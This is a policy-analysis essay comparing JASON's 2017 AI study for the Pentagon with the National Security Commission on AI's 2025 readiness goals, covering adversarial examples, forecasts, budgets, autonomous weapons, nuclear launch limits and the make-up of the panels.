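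To show how deep learning can fail, JASON used an experiment from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014). They began with a photograph that a Google image classifier labeled a panda with 57.7 percent confidence. For each number in the image, they calculated whether raising or lowering it would increase the classifier's error, then shifted it in that direction by 0.007, about the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. On its own, the added pattern looks like colored static, and the classifier labeled it a nematode, a kind of worm, with 8.2 percent confidence. The altered photograph still looks like a panda, but the classifier labeled it a gibbon with 99.3 percent confidence.

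JASON took this as proof that a space of so many dimensions would always contain "pockets" that a network gets wrong. Goodfellow and colleagues had instead attributed the errors to networks behaving too much like simple linear sums. Suppose a classifier computes such a sum over n inputs with weights of average size m. If someone changes every input by a tiny amount ε in the direction that raises the sum, the total rises by ε × m × n. For JASON's three-million-number image and a step of 0.007, that is 21,000 times the average weight size, though no single number has visibly changed. On this account, the errors fill broad regions rather than pockets, and an attacker who knows the right direction will find them almost anywhere.

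For a military user, this is in some ways worse than JASON's version. Different networks, even those trained on different data, often make the same mistake on the same doctored image, so an enemy could prepare a deception on its own equipment. Combining networks gave little protection. A group of twelve, trained to recognize handwritten digits, still misclassified 91.1 percent of images doctored to fool the whole group. Goodfellow and colleagues partly remedied the problem by including doctored digits in the training. This cut a network's error rate on such images from 89.4 to 17.9 percent, although the network still assigned high confidence to its remaining mistakes.

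The panda example has limited military relevance because the experimenters could edit the image directly. An enemy who wants to hide a truck from a drone has to paint the truck, and the paint has to work in rain and from several angles. JASON's broader worry was that, even without an enemy's interference, a network can give a wrong answer with near-total confidence on an input that gives a human supervisor no reason for suspicion. JASON thought companies might tolerate such mistakes in some products, but the armed forces probably could not.

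The Defense Science Board had also singled out testing as an obstacle to adoption, but it mostly blamed Pentagon procedures designed for equipment that does not change. If JASON was right, better procedures would solve only part of the problem, because researchers did not yet know how to establish what a trained network would do. JASON suggested making the network one component of a larger system, with more conventional software supervising it.

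### From craft to engineering

JASON thought deep learning could outgrow this immaturity. It compared the field with the history of software, using a scheme that the computer scientist Mary Shaw published in 1990. In JASON's summary, a technical field starts as a craft, practiced by virtuosos and talented amateurs. It becomes commercial when people learn to produce its goods for sale, still using procedures found by trial and error. It becomes professional engineering only when it has a science to support those procedures, along with trained professionals and quantitative analysis. Compilers, the programs that translate human-written code into machine instructions, went through all three stages. JASON put deep learning early in the commercial stage.

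Shaw writes in the slides for *Progress toward an Engineering Discipline of Software* that engineering, the final stage, lets ordinary people do what formerly took virtuosos. In a talk covered in InfoQ's *Software* (2015), Shaw said that one mark of engineering is that analyzing a design should predict the properties of the finished product. By JASON's account, deep learning fails that test almost completely, because engineers learn what a network does by running it.

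The comparison with software also gives some idea of how long AI might take to become an engineering discipline. In 2015, twenty-five years after raising the question, Shaw was still asking how far software had come toward being one. JASON judged software's progress more favorably, saying that the industry's methods for handling very large programs had clearly become professional engineering since 1990. Even on that view, the change took about a quarter of a century. JASON did not say when it expected AI to make the same transition, so its remarks about stages are not a forecast.

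Meanwhile the armed forces would have to work with existing AI. JASON noted that meeting 80 percent of a need is a good start and sometimes enough for a commercial product, but many military uses require the other 20 percent too. It imagined a convoy in which only the first truck has a driver and the others follow. This would work on a highway, but the convoy would run into trouble if a traffic light changed when half the trucks had passed, one of them got a flat tire, or the driver took a wrong turn and the whole column had to reverse. No single case is very hard, but there are a great many of them, and somebody has to solve each one.

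JASON thought the military would find it easier to use AI to recognize targets. Engineers used to build careful models of each target and code their measurements by hand. With machine learning, they could train a network on pictures of targets and non-targets, then retrain it when the enemy introduced something new. To benefit, the Pentagon would have to buy systems that it could update easily, under purchasing rules that allowed regular retraining. It would also have to write error rates into its requirements. A single accuracy figure doesn't show that some errors are much worse than others, and JASON warned that commercial developers had found it very hard to anticipate all the serious ones. It wanted testers to go beyond the official requirements and probe for unexpected weaknesses.

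### Expectations that events can check

JASON made few dated predictions, but several of its statements are specific enough to compare with what happened later.

| JASON's statement | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Policy, more than technical readiness, was holding back self-driving vehicles | Years of further technical work after regulators had allowed the cars on the road |
| Autonomous tactical ground vehicles would need at least a decade of hard work | Dependable vehicles in general military service before 2027 |
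| Researchers sized their networks to train in two weeks or less on 8 to 16 GPUs | Leading networks, already in 2016, that needed far more |
| Most further gains in chip performance would come from better architecture and better-optimized networks | A return to large gains from finer manufacturing alone |
| GPUs would catch up almost entirely with specialized chips for training networks | Specialized chips that kept a clear lead |
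| Deep learning would probably become a building block in hybrid systems | Continued success for systems that are little more than one large network |

JASON's two statements about self-driving vehicles are hard to reconcile. In its summary and its chapter on deep learning, JASON said that the vehicles were waiting mainly for policy to change. In its chapter on military uses, it said that after millions of hours of training on the road, their performance was "only now becoming acceptable in benign environments". It listed difficulties including snow, missing lane markings, careless children and windblown garbage cans. Handling snow is a technical problem that a change in policy wouldn't solve. The military chapter is more persuasive because it gives reasons, while JASON made the claim about policy almost in passing, as a surprising result of the deep learning revolution.

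The statement about GPUs describes practice in 2016, but JASON's reasoning also includes an expectation about future hardware. Training a network took between 10¹⁸ and 10²¹ arithmetic operations. A single GPU, at about 10¹³ operations per second, would need anything from a day to three years, so researchers linked several together. A cluster of eight could process 190 times as many images per second as a good conventional processor. If researchers doubled both the network and the data, the training time would quadruple, and JASON wrote that hardware would have to become four times faster to keep training within two weeks. JASON knew that researchers could instead use many more chips, since it mentioned that the Chinese company Baidu had managed 128 at once. It also found that leading research increasingly required organizations with large "farms" of GPUs, but it did not consider what would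 happen if some of them spent a thousand times more.

JASON was cautious about the chips themselves. For decades, each generation of smaller transistors had delivered about 180 percent more computation for the same energy, but that gain had dropped to about 20 percent. JASON therefore looked to chip designs better suited to neural networks, and to leaner networks. Researchers had already shown they could remove 90 percent of the connections in some layers without losing accuracy.

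JASON favored hybrids partly because of methods that needed less data than deep learning. In one case, researchers wrote a program that encoded how people form letters from pen strokes and could then learn to recognize a new character from a single example. Another system encoded what natural earthquakes look like, to help detect secret nuclear tests in recordings from 147 seismic stations worldwide. Its developers predicted that it would miss about 60 percent fewer nuclear events than the existing, labor-intensive method.

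These were real advantages, especially for armed forces that may have few pictures of an enemy's newest equipment. But JASON used "hybrid" very loosely. The word fits AlphaGo, which paired neural networks with a search through possible moves, but JASON also applied it to speech recognition systems that combined several kinds of neural network, and to a design in which one network generates fakes and another tries to detect them. With so broad a definition, the prediction that hybrids would prosper was almost certain to come true.

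### What JASON recommended

JASON advised the Pentagon to keep a "modest" portfolio in artificial general intelligence, much less than its sponsor had wanted, because the field was not advancing rapidly. JASON saw far more promise in using AI to assist people, which it considered closer to practical use and deserving of significant support.

JASON also recommended that the Pentagon employ people who understood AI well enough to follow the field and buy wisely, and that it fund basic research in the fastest-moving areas, not only in deep learning. The department should help turn AI into an engineering discipline, giving priority to the "ilities" (reliability, maintainability and similar qualities). It should also save and label the data from its own operations, share data and computing power with its researchers, and look for small-device uses of AI that might justify special chips.

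Unlike the Defense Science Board's pilot projects, JASON's recommendations have no prices or deadlines. Most of them would also have left the Pentagon little worse off if JASON had misjudged the technology. Following them all would have given the department expert staff, well-organized data and plenty of GPUs, which would have been useful whichever branch of AI advanced fastest. The exception was the advice on AGI, which depended on JASON's view of where the field was heading.

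### Existential risk and the press

The sponsor's fourth question mentioned a January 2015 open letter about the pitfalls of AI. JASON replied that the supposed "existential threats" from AI seemed "at best uninformed" to most computer scientists. It argued that these fears came from dire predictions about AGI, a small area of research, and had little to do with the directions in which AI was advancing.

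JASON cited no survey for its account of what most computer scientists thought. It relied on a Stanford study by seventeen authors, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (Stone, Brooks and colleagues, 2016). The study considered the years up to 2030. It found no cause for concern that AI was an "imminent" threat to humankind, and judged machines with long-term goals of their own unlikely in the near future. Its finding about the threat is narrower than JASON's, because a person can believe that a danger is not imminent and still think it serious enough to study. JASON offered no argument against that position.

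The letter was mild and didn't mention extinction. As published in the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), it predicts huge benefits, calls for research to avoid pitfalls, and says that AI systems "must do what we want them to do". JASON's discussion made the letter sound more alarming than it was by presenting it alongside much stronger remarks by two of its signers, the physicist Stephen Hawking and the businessman Elon Musk.

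The signatures also did not come mainly from outside the field. Stuart Russell, Tom Dietterich and Peter Norvig, three computer scientists who briefed JASON, were among the early signers listed in CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), an announcement by a Cambridge center that studies existential risk. Four of the Stanford study's authors signed the letter too. Signing did not commit anyone to Musk's opinions, but it shows that leading researchers saw no conflict between dismissing an imminent threat and worrying about control. JASON was closer to their view than its language suggests, because it told the sponsor that nobody could yet verify AI systems properly and that the Pentagon should help fix this.

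JASON appealed to professional opinion when it called the idea that AI poses an existential threat uninformed. Experts disagree about whether that idea is right, but some people who build the most advanced systems now hold it, so JASON's appeal would be much harder to make today. In September 2026, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent, and other senior researchers voiced similar fears. The AI researcher Gary Marcus said he knew of no realistic way for that to happen, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, called the warnings a "doom loop".

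JASON's dismissal of an imminent AI threat drew the headlines in January 2017. Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists, who first reported on the study, mainly emphasized the difference between AI and AGI and the difficulty of showing that AI systems are safe. Motherboard then ran the headline *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity*, which Slashdot, a technology discussion site, repeated word for word. The headline went further than JASON, which had said that the threat was not imminent and that talk of such a threat misread the current research.

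The Motherboard article was more careful than its title. It noted that JASON had seen only unclassified work, and it quoted Max Tegmark, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, who agreed that existential threats were unlikely in the near term but called autonomous weapons a crucial issue and wanted an international treaty on them. Andrew Owen Martin, an analyst and the secretary of a British AI society, went much further than JASON and compared the pursuit of AGI to digging a tunnel to the moon. A Pentagon spokesperson said only that the department reads all of JASON's reports and considers them carefully when deciding what research to fund.

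## The National Security Commission's 2025 readiness deadline

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) set deadlines and funding amounts for many of its recommendations, and often drafted the legislation they required. JASON's advice to the Pentagon had included no deadlines or costs. The NSCAI reported to the president and Congress, who can change budgets and reorganize departments, while JASON had reported to a research office.

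### A commission that wrote bills

Section 1051 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019 created NSCAI and listed the subjects it was to examine. According to the *Preface* to NSCAI's final report, these included research, the workforce, data standards, ethics and the risks of military use. The future evolution of AI came last, so judging the pace of the technology was only a small part of the commission's job.

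The commission began work in the spring of 2019. Its executive director, Yll Bajraktari, led a full-time staff, and government departments lent the commission civilians and officers. His *Letter from the Executive Director* describes "countless briefings", some of them classified, and contact with hundreds of people in industry, universities, civil society and government. The commission divided its subject into "lines of effort", including one on research led by Andrew Moore. Mignon Clyburn worked on the workforce and ethics. One set of proposals from 2020 contained 35 recommendations under six such lines, according to Defense Daily's *National Security Commission Approves Latest AI Recommendations*.

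NSCAI published throughout its work, issuing an initial report in July 2019, interim reports in November 2019 and October 2020, and quarterly memos. Its *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020) argued that holding the commission's ideas back for another year would not serve the national interest. At a March 12, 2021 hearing, Representative James Langevin credited those first-quarter proposals with thirteen provisions in the defense authorization act that followed (U.S. House of Representatives, *Final Recommendations of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*, 2021).

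The commission streamed a meeting for the first time in July 2020, after a federal court ruled that it had to open its meetings to the public, as Broadband Breakfast's *National Security Commission on AI Votes Unanimously on Recommendations* (2020) reported. It held five public sessions totaling about 15 hours and invited written comments. In one comment, the Future of Life Institute (2020) and two other organizations concerned with AI risk urged the commission to make pandemics part of its main work. The final report called for biosecurity to become a "top-tier priority".

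That report was about 750 pages long, with sixteen chapters, detailed action plans that the commission called "blueprints", draft executive orders and an appendix of draft legislation. At the hearing, Representative Stephen Lynch joked that Congress usually assumes a document that long was compiled so that nobody would read it. He was happy to find that the commission had already done much of the drafting for him.

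JASON's technical studies included equations and error rates that a critic could check, whereas NSCAI worked toward consensus and approved its report unanimously, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021). NSCAI put a summary of the intelligence on rivals' military AI in a classified annex, which outsiders can't examine. Its two guiding principles were transparency and "the need for action", so it was unlikely to conclude that the government could take its time. The method suited the task, since no equation gives the right size for a research budget, but the unanimous vote doesn't show how confident the fifteen commissioners were in their judgments about China or the 2025 deadline.

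### What "AI-ready" meant

*AI and Warfare*, the third chapter of the NSCAI report, defines an AI-ready Department of Defense as one whose troops have "baseline digital literacy" and can use the computing systems and programs needed for "ubiquitous AI integration" in training, exercises and operations. The definition sets no number of AI weapons, so an army could meet it while relying mostly on old equipment. Even thousands of AI-enabled drones might not be enough if most soldiers had no training and no access to the software.

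NSCAI's *Final Report* set the Pentagon two goals for 2025. One was to lay the foundations for widespread use of AI: shared infrastructure, a digitally literate workforce, and faster buying, budgeting and oversight. The other was to achieve "military AI readiness", which also required new ways of fighting, a joint network and cooperation with allies. Robert Work, the commission's vice chair and a former deputy secretary of defense, conflated the two goals at the hearing when he said that AI-ready meant having the foundation in place, which is an easier standard. According to the report's chapter on warfare, a military with the right technical foundations would still be at a disadvantage if it did not change how it fought.

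The table below draws on the report and the commissioners' testimony.

| Part of readiness | What NSCAI wanted |
|---|---|
| Digital infrastructure | A shared system with secure cloud computing, AI software, powerful computers and a place to develop new applications |
| Data | Access through that system to data, algorithms and trained models; a network to move and process data securely |
| Workforce | Careers in software, data science and AI; AI training for junior leaders; a technology certificate that senior officers would need for critical posts |
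| Acquisition | Wider use of buying procedures suited to software; commercial products for administration and logistics |
| Budget | Reform of planning and budgeting; a fund to carry prototypes into service; less money for weapons ill-suited to AI |
| Leadership | A steering committee including the intelligence agencies; a bigger role for the Pentagon's head of research in deciding what the forces require |
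| Ways of fighting | New operating concepts, developed with technologists; one network open to all the services |
| Allies | Compatible systems and common standards with NATO, the Five Eyes intelligence partners and countries in the Indo-Pacific |

Only some of these have an obvious finishing point. An official can check whether a steering committee exists, but "baseline digital literacy" could mean an afternoon's online course or a year of study. NSCAI left the measures to the Pentagon, which was to set performance goals for AI and digital readiness by the end of 2021. There was good reason for this, since the Pentagon knew its own forces best. But the commission therefore announced the deadline before anyone had decided how to tell whether the military had met it, and the department would set the standards for judging its own progress.

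### Dates and money

The Pentagon was also to define the architecture of the joint network by the end of 2021. In his testimony, Work said he wanted the performance goals even sooner, by the end of fiscal year 2021 on September 30, seven months after the commission reported. The intelligence agencies had the longest deadline and were to seek to fully automate many tasks by 2030, VentureBeat reported.

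The commission wanted $8 billion a year for defense research on AI by 2025, up from about $1.5 billion at the time, according to Marine Corps Times (2021). It also wanted $32 billion a year for civilian research by fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. The two add up to the $40 billion a year that Eric Schmidt, the chair, mentioned to the House.

NSCAI's *Accelerating AI Innovation* (2021), one of the action plans, would reach the civilian figure of $32 billion in fiscal 2026 by doubling the budget every year from a base of $1 billion in fiscal 2020. The arithmetic works if the budget first doubles in fiscal 2022, to $2 billion, perhaps because 2021 was already well under way. Six doublings, starting in 2021, would give $64 billion. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, later used the same schedule in *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI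 Leadership* and found that the government had invested roughly $3.3 billion in fiscal 2025, against the $16 billion planned.

Some of the civilian money would have gone through a new National Technology Foundation, an agency for turning science into working technology, with an eventual budget of $20 billion a year for AI and other fields. The commission also wanted 30 more national AI research institutes, at a total cost of $600 million. It was less clear who would do the extra research. In its action plan, the commission complained that companies were already drawing professors and graduate students away from universities. It proposed spending part of the money on fellowships and long grants to keep them there, but the budget was supposed to double within a year, and training a researcher takes several.

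### The argument for hurrying

NSCAI began its case by arguing that AI would spread through military work, from undersea operations to the back office, rather than produce one decisive weapon. Its clearest example was targeting. At the time, when a sensor detected something, a series of people typically passed the data along to a ship, aircraft or battery that could shoot. Software could take over some of these steps and later connect many sensors and weapons in a web.

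In the commission's *Joint Written Testimony*, Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2021) also argued that human operators could not keep up with AI-enabled cyberattacks, drone swarms or missile raids without help from AI, and that trying to do so was "an invitation to disaster".

The targeting example is persuasive because machine learning was already good at sorting images and signals. There was much less evidence that a force without AI would lose to one that had it. The joint testimony acknowledged that AI-enabled attacks had so far been limited, and called them "the tip of the iceberg". This prediction about future wars may have been right, but the Defense Science Board had given good reasons in 2016 why AI's commercial success might not carry over to combat.

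The commission's next premise was that China might overtake the United States. It wrote that China "possesses the might, talent, and ambition" to become the world's leader in AI within a decade "if current trends do not change". That condition makes the forecast hard to disprove, because if China were not clearly ahead by 2031, the commission could say that the United States had taken its advice.

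The condition tended to weaken when others repeated it. At the hearing, Representative Elise Stefanik said the commission had concluded that China "will achieve superiority" within the decade unless the United States solved its organizational and investment problems by 2025. The executive summary does not connect the two dates this way.

Schmidt was more measured when a member asked whether China was already leading. He said the United States was "a little bit ahead" and did better in algorithms, while China did better in financial transactions, electronic commerce and surveillance. Gilman Louie, another commissioner, relied more on China's stated goals, which he said were to compete with the United States in AI by 2025, surpass it by 2030 and be able to win any conflict anywhere by 2049. Such goals are weak evidence of what a government can do. Representative Rick Larsen made much the same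 point when he asked why the United States didn't simply declare that it would lead by 2029. He suspected China would say it was leading in 2030 whether or not it was.

NSCAI also worried that the United States would lose its national lead in AI, which depends on researchers, companies and chips, and that its military would lose its technical advantage. It said the armed forces could lose that advantage within a decade if they did not adopt AI faster. A country can lead in AI without having a military advantage, and the commission complained largely that American companies were far ahead of their government. The threat to the national lead is a reason to spend more on civilian research, but only the threat to the military's advantage supports a readiness deadline for the Pentagon.

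The commission had better evidence for its premise that adoption takes years. Datanami quoted one comment from the release of the final report: "You can't just flip a switch." Schmidt told the House he knew many software companies that wanted to work with the Pentagon but could not find a buyer there. He said that while running the Defense Innovation Board, he had met a brilliant young cyberattack analyst during a review concerning Russia, whose rotation required a move to a nontechnical post the following week. Clyburn said many government experts who spoke to the commission early in its work had since left because they could not continue working on AI.

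These anecdotes describe rules that anyone can look up, and they come from people who had spent time inside the system. According to Schmidt and Work's *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, business leaders on the commission were frustrated by slow government progress for the opposite reason, which was that they knew large institutions could adopt AI.

The commission put computing, data and trained people ahead of particular weapons because the slowest changes had to start first. Like JASON's advice on staff and data, most of this would have been useful however the technology developed. It would also have been worth doing if China had made no progress, so the military goals depended less on China's progress than the commission's language implied.

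### Why 2025?

These premises suggest a range of years rather than a particular one. The executive summary and the joint written testimony repeat the 2025 date without explaining why it was chosen over 2023 or 2028. If the United States might lose its advantage by about 2031, and the military needs several years to make use of good foundations, the middle of the decade is a sensible time to finish laying them. China's own 2025 goal, which Louie cited, may have made the year attractive. The deadline was also four years away, or one presidential term, so the officials receiving the report might still be in office to answer for the result.

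The commission's staffing plans were poorly suited to its 2025 deadline. It called the shortage of digital talent the greatest impediment to being AI-ready by then, and its boldest remedy was a Digital Service Academy, a new university that would charge no tuition but require graduates to work for the government for five years. Clyburn told the House that the first class could take up to seven years to graduate. Even if Congress had founded the academy on the day of the hearing, its first graduates might not have started work until 2028.

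Stefanik noticed this and asked what the government could do sooner. Clyburn suggested a specialist corps within each agency, larger scholarship programs, and a civilian reserve whose members would serve at least 38 days a year. Work added that the armed forces already employed many capable young programmers and only had to identify them and put them on software teams. He said this was why the commissioners were confident about 2025. But identifying programmers would not by itself have kept them, since Clyburn had just testified that experts were leaving the government because they could not stay on an AI track and be promoted.

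### General AI and the limits of existing systems

The executive summary, which sets the 2025 goals, does not mention artificial general intelligence. NSCAI was planning for narrower systems. In *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, the report's introduction to the technology, the commission wrote that the "age of deployed AI" had begun, with ordinary phones and cars already using it. It said that existing systems had "narrow and deep competencies" and differed fundamentally from people, and that even the best lacked common sense.

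The commission listed more general AI last among its eleven priorities for civilian research. It wanted researchers to study how machines might learn efficiently without supervision, use common sense, explain causes, monitor themselves, and apply what they had learned on one task to another. The entry gives no dates for these goals. JASON had recommended only a modest portfolio in general intelligence because the field was not advancing rapidly. NSCAI gave a different reason for government funding, describing the eleven priorities as areas that might not attract significant private investment.

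The commission had seen GPT-3 and was less sure than JASON of what would come next. "Forecasting the future of AI is difficult," it wrote, noting that few people five years earlier would have predicted programs whose writing was almost indistinguishable from a person's. It expected the next decade of research to focus, probably, on building existing knowledge into AI, new ways of learning, and more robust and general systems. Yet the conclusion of the executive summary lists continued acceleration among the things "we now know". If taken literally, that claim conflicts with the commission's caution about forecasting, and it appears in the part of the report that busy officials were most likely to read.

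NSCAI largely agreed with JASON about the weaknesses of machine learning. According to a note to the introduction, trained systems can pick up and amplify biases in their data, are hard to interpret, need many labeled examples and may fail when conditions change. Louie warned that an enemy might feed machines false information to make them do the wrong thing. Discussing how to explain accidents, Work pointed out that engineers can trace an error through the code of an older, rule-based program but may never learn exactly why a machine-learning system chose as it did.

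The commission wrote that if AI systems often failed or behaved unpredictably, leaders would not adopt them, operators would not use them and Congress would not fund them. It therefore asked for research on security and reliability and for more capacity to test and evaluate systems. But it did not say how reliable a system had to be before wide use, and the 2025 deadline applied whether or not the research had succeeded.

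### Autonomous weapons

Congress had told NSCAI to study the risks of military AI, including escalation and the laws of war, according to The Cipher Brief. The commission gave its views in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, the fourth chapter of its report. It judged that properly designed and tested autonomous weapons could comply with international humanitarian law, which protects civilians and others in war, if a human commander or operator authorized their use. It thought the Pentagon's existing procedures could ensure that American weapons were safe and reliable, and saw little evidence that rivals had equally rigorous procedures. It did not support a global ban on autonomous weapons.

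The Commission's confidence in the procedures is hard to reconcile with its own research plans. Its action plan for civilian research called for a better understanding of how to test AI systems and for improved ways to "explore, predict, and control" their behavior. JASON had found verification methods immature in 2017. A careful procedure may be adequate in the sense that it can keep an untestable weapon out of service, but it can't make the weapon testable. A military rushing to be ready by 2025 would also be under pressure to approve some doubtful systems.

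Critics of the chapter focused on the danger to civilians. An article in Just Security, an online forum on law and security, argued that NSCAI should have looked harder at the threat that unpredictable weapons pose to civilians and to international law. An autonomous weapon selects and strikes targets without human intervention, so its user does not choose a specific target. Asked about this at the hearing, Work cited the Pentagon's rule on "appropriate" human judgment and its law-of-war manual, which he said forbids transferring responsibility to a machine. He also testified that AI could reduce civilian casualties by making targeting more precise.

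Work also said that people would always make the decisions over human life, which his sources do not quite support. A commander who releases a weapon that finds its own targets has made a decision and is responsible for it, but the machine chooses whom or what to strike. The Defense Science Board's proposed minefield had raised the same difficulty. The disagreement is over whether authorizing the weapon is enough to count as a human decision over life, and the commission assumed that it was.

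NSCAI opposed a ban, arguing that nobody could yet verify compliance with arms control on AI weapons and that a treaty was neither feasible nor in American interests. The Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* contrasted this position with the view of human rights and arms control advocates that no one can trust fully autonomous weapons to obey the laws of war. The commission also wanted American diplomats to warn allies that joining a treaty against such weapons could make it harder to fight alongside the United States. It did ask for international standards on developing and testing the weapons, and for research into how to verify future agreements and prevent the technology from spreading.

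### Nuclear launch and the race with China

NSCAI set one firm limit, that only human beings may authorize the use of nuclear weapons. It asked the United States to state this publicly, including in its next review of nuclear policy, and to seek similar commitments from Russia and China. Robert Work, the commission's vice chair, described the limit more narrowly to the House, as a ban on machines ordering a preemptive nuclear strike. The report's version also covers retaliation.

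The commission admitted that no one could verify such promises but believed they could still help, because a country is less tempted to build a risky automatic launch system if it is somewhat confident its rivals are not building one. The commission also noted that leaders who trusted machines more than people to carry out a launch order might want such a system anyway, and that a political agreement would probably not change their minds.

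This weakens the commission's argument against restricting autonomous weapons. If an unverifiable promise may reduce nuclear danger, the lack of verification isn't enough reason to reject every limit on other weapons. The commission could answer that a political pledge would require little of the United States, while a binding treaty would make it give up something useful. That is reasonable, but it depends on the weapons' military value and very little on verification.

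The line also left machines a large role in nuclear decisions. In a footnote, NSCAI said AI should help with early warning by detecting launches and comparing readings from different sensors to rule out false alarms. A president would still give the order, but might have only minutes to decide and little information beyond the machine's report.

The most general objection to the commission's work is that it treats AI as a race. Two countries that each cite the other's ambitions as a reason to hurry can end up fielding weapons that neither has tested properly. Commissioners Schmidt and Work wrote that the country "should embrace the AI competition", and Louie, another commissioner, told the House that Americans had to prepare for "this next arms race". The commission itself warned that unchecked use of autonomous weapons could cause unintended escalation.

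Schmidt and Work replied that competition speeds up innovation. They wrote that the United States should race together with its partners on projects that benefit everyone, such as vaccines, but that it had to win against China. They had less patience with critics of the cost, declaring that this was no time for "abstract criticism of industrial policy or fears of deficit spending". They compared the research budget to the Interstate Highway System, which Congress had funded with $10 billion in 1956, or $96 billion in 2021 dollars. But their reply does not address the fear that each side in an arms race will cut its safety checks to keep up, which faster innovation makes more likely.

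The commission's proposals for talks are a better answer. It wanted to discuss AI with Russia in an existing security dialogue and to create a similar one with China, where each side could describe how a crisis might escalate and the Americans could argue for rigorous testing. China had resisted such a dialogue for nearly a decade, although the commission saw recent signs of interest. The commission gave these proposals less implementation planning than the rest of its program. Its *Appendices and Blueprints* lists an action plan for every chapter of the report except the one on autonomous weapons and escalation.

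## Who sat on the panels and who briefed them

The Defense Science Board listed its members, advisers and briefers at the back of its study. JASON named its briefers but not its authors. NSCAI named its commissioners. It later had to release many of its meeting agendas because of a lawsuit by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a nonprofit research center in Washington.

The table below counts each person once, under the organization the panel listed for them. Service academies and military research offices count as government. The defense industry category includes laboratories that work mainly for the government, such as Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, and In-Q-Tel, which invests in startups for the intelligence agencies. The university category includes independent research institutes. The Board's members include its two chairs but not its government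 advisers or support staff.

| Affiliation | Board members | Board briefers | JASON briefers | NSCAI commissioners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military and government | 4 | 16 | 7 | 0 |
| Defense industry and federally funded laboratories | 20 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Commercial technology firms | 5 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Universities and independent institutes | 8 | 0 | 9 | 4 |
| Think tanks | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Consultants, small firms and others | 22 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
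| **Total** | **59** | **25** | **17** | **15** |

### The Board's insiders

The Board's list identifies members by the jobs they held at the time, which can hide much of their earlier careers. Fifteen of the 59 appear only as "Private Consultant". Nine members have retired military ranks, and seven others have the title "Honorable", which in Washington usually marks a former senior official. One of the seven, Zachary Lemnios, counts in the table as a technology executive because he then worked for IBM. Only four other members came from commercial technology firms, one each from Amazon, Google, IBM and Technicolor.

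Craig Fields, another of the "private consultants", took part in the study and also chaired the whole Defense Science Board. As chair, he signed the memo that sent the study to the Pentagon, writing that he "fully" endorsed every recommendation.

The briefers were even closer to the Pentagon than the members. Sixteen of the 25 came from government or the military, including five from DARPA. Frank Kendall, who had ordered the study, and Robert Work, then the deputy secretary of defense, briefed the panel at the same session in March 2015. Michael Gilmore, who ran the Pentagon's operational testing, spoke in July. No briefer came from a civilian university, and the only one from a large computing company was Guru Banavar of IBM. The study was strong on Pentagon procedures and weak on technical forecasts, which is consistent with the list of briefers but doesn't prove that the choice of briefers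 caused either.

Hardly any of the members stood to lose if the Pentagon spent more on autonomy. Boeing, Lockheed and L-3, which sell to the military, each had an employee among the members. The Board also proposed that the Marine Corps and its partners work with a federally funded or university-affiliated research center to develop a team of support drones. Fourteen members worked for such centers, so the Board was recommending work that could go to its members' employers. The project would have cost only $40 million, though, and these centers were a sensible choice for it.

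### JASON's unnamed authors

The author field on the cover form of JASON's report is blank. The report lists two contacts but doesn't identify either as an author. Anonymity may help scientists tell a sponsor what it doesn't want to hear, but it also prevents readers from checking the authors' expertise or possible conflicts of interest.

Of the seventeen people who briefed JASON, nine were academics, seven worked for the government, and one, Peter Norvig, came from Google. None came from a chip company, although JASON devoted a chapter to hardware and made some of its most specific predictions there.

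David Han, an official in the sponsor's office, arranged the briefings. The office wanted a science of general machine intelligence, and the program reflected this. Seven of the seventeen talk titles mentioned general or human-level intelligence. John Laird of the University of Michigan, for example, spoke on "The Cognitive Architecture Approach to General Artificial Intelligence". Only one title mentioned deep learning, the subject of most of JASON's report.

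JASON recommended a modest effort on general intelligence, although someone who had seen only this program of briefings might have expected it to endorse a large one. Its members evidently discounted much of what their sponsor had arranged for them to hear, so the list of briefers does not show what they believed.

### NSCAI's fifteen commissioners

The commissioners' posts below are those that NSCAI and NSCAI's *Commissioner Bios* gave in the final report of March 2021.

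| Commissioner | Post | Nominated by |
|---|---|---|
| Eric Schmidt (chair) | Co-founder, Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic venture; former chief executive of Google | Rep. Mac Thornberry (R) |
| Robert Work (vice chair) | Owner, TeamWork, a defense consultancy; former deputy secretary of defense | Sen. Jack Reed (D) |
| Safra Catz | Chief executive, Oracle | Rep. Devin Nunes (R) |
| Steve Chien | Head of the AI group, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory | Rep. Adam Schiff (D) |
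| Mignon Clyburn | Principal, MLC Strategies; former federal communications commissioner | Rep. Frank Pallone (D) |
| Chris Darby | Chief executive, In-Q-Tel | Sen. Mark Warner (D) |
| Kenneth Ford | Chief executive, Institute for Human & Machine Cognition | Senate Commerce Committee |
| José-Marie Griffiths | President, Dakota State University | Sen. John Thune (R) |
| Eric Horvitz | Chief scientific officer, Microsoft | Rep. Adam Smith (D) |
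| Andy Jassy | Chief executive, Amazon Web Services | Rep. Greg Walden (R) |
| Gilman Louie | Partner, Alsop Louie Partners, a venture capital firm; first chief executive of In-Q-Tel | Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross |
| William Mark | Head of computing research, SRI International | Defense Secretary James Mattis |
| Jason Matheny | Director, Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown University | Sen. Richard Burr (R) |
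| Katharina McFarland | Chair, Board of Army Research and Development, National Academies | Sen. Jim Inhofe (R) |
| Andrew Moore | Head of Google Cloud AI | Defense Secretary James Mattis |

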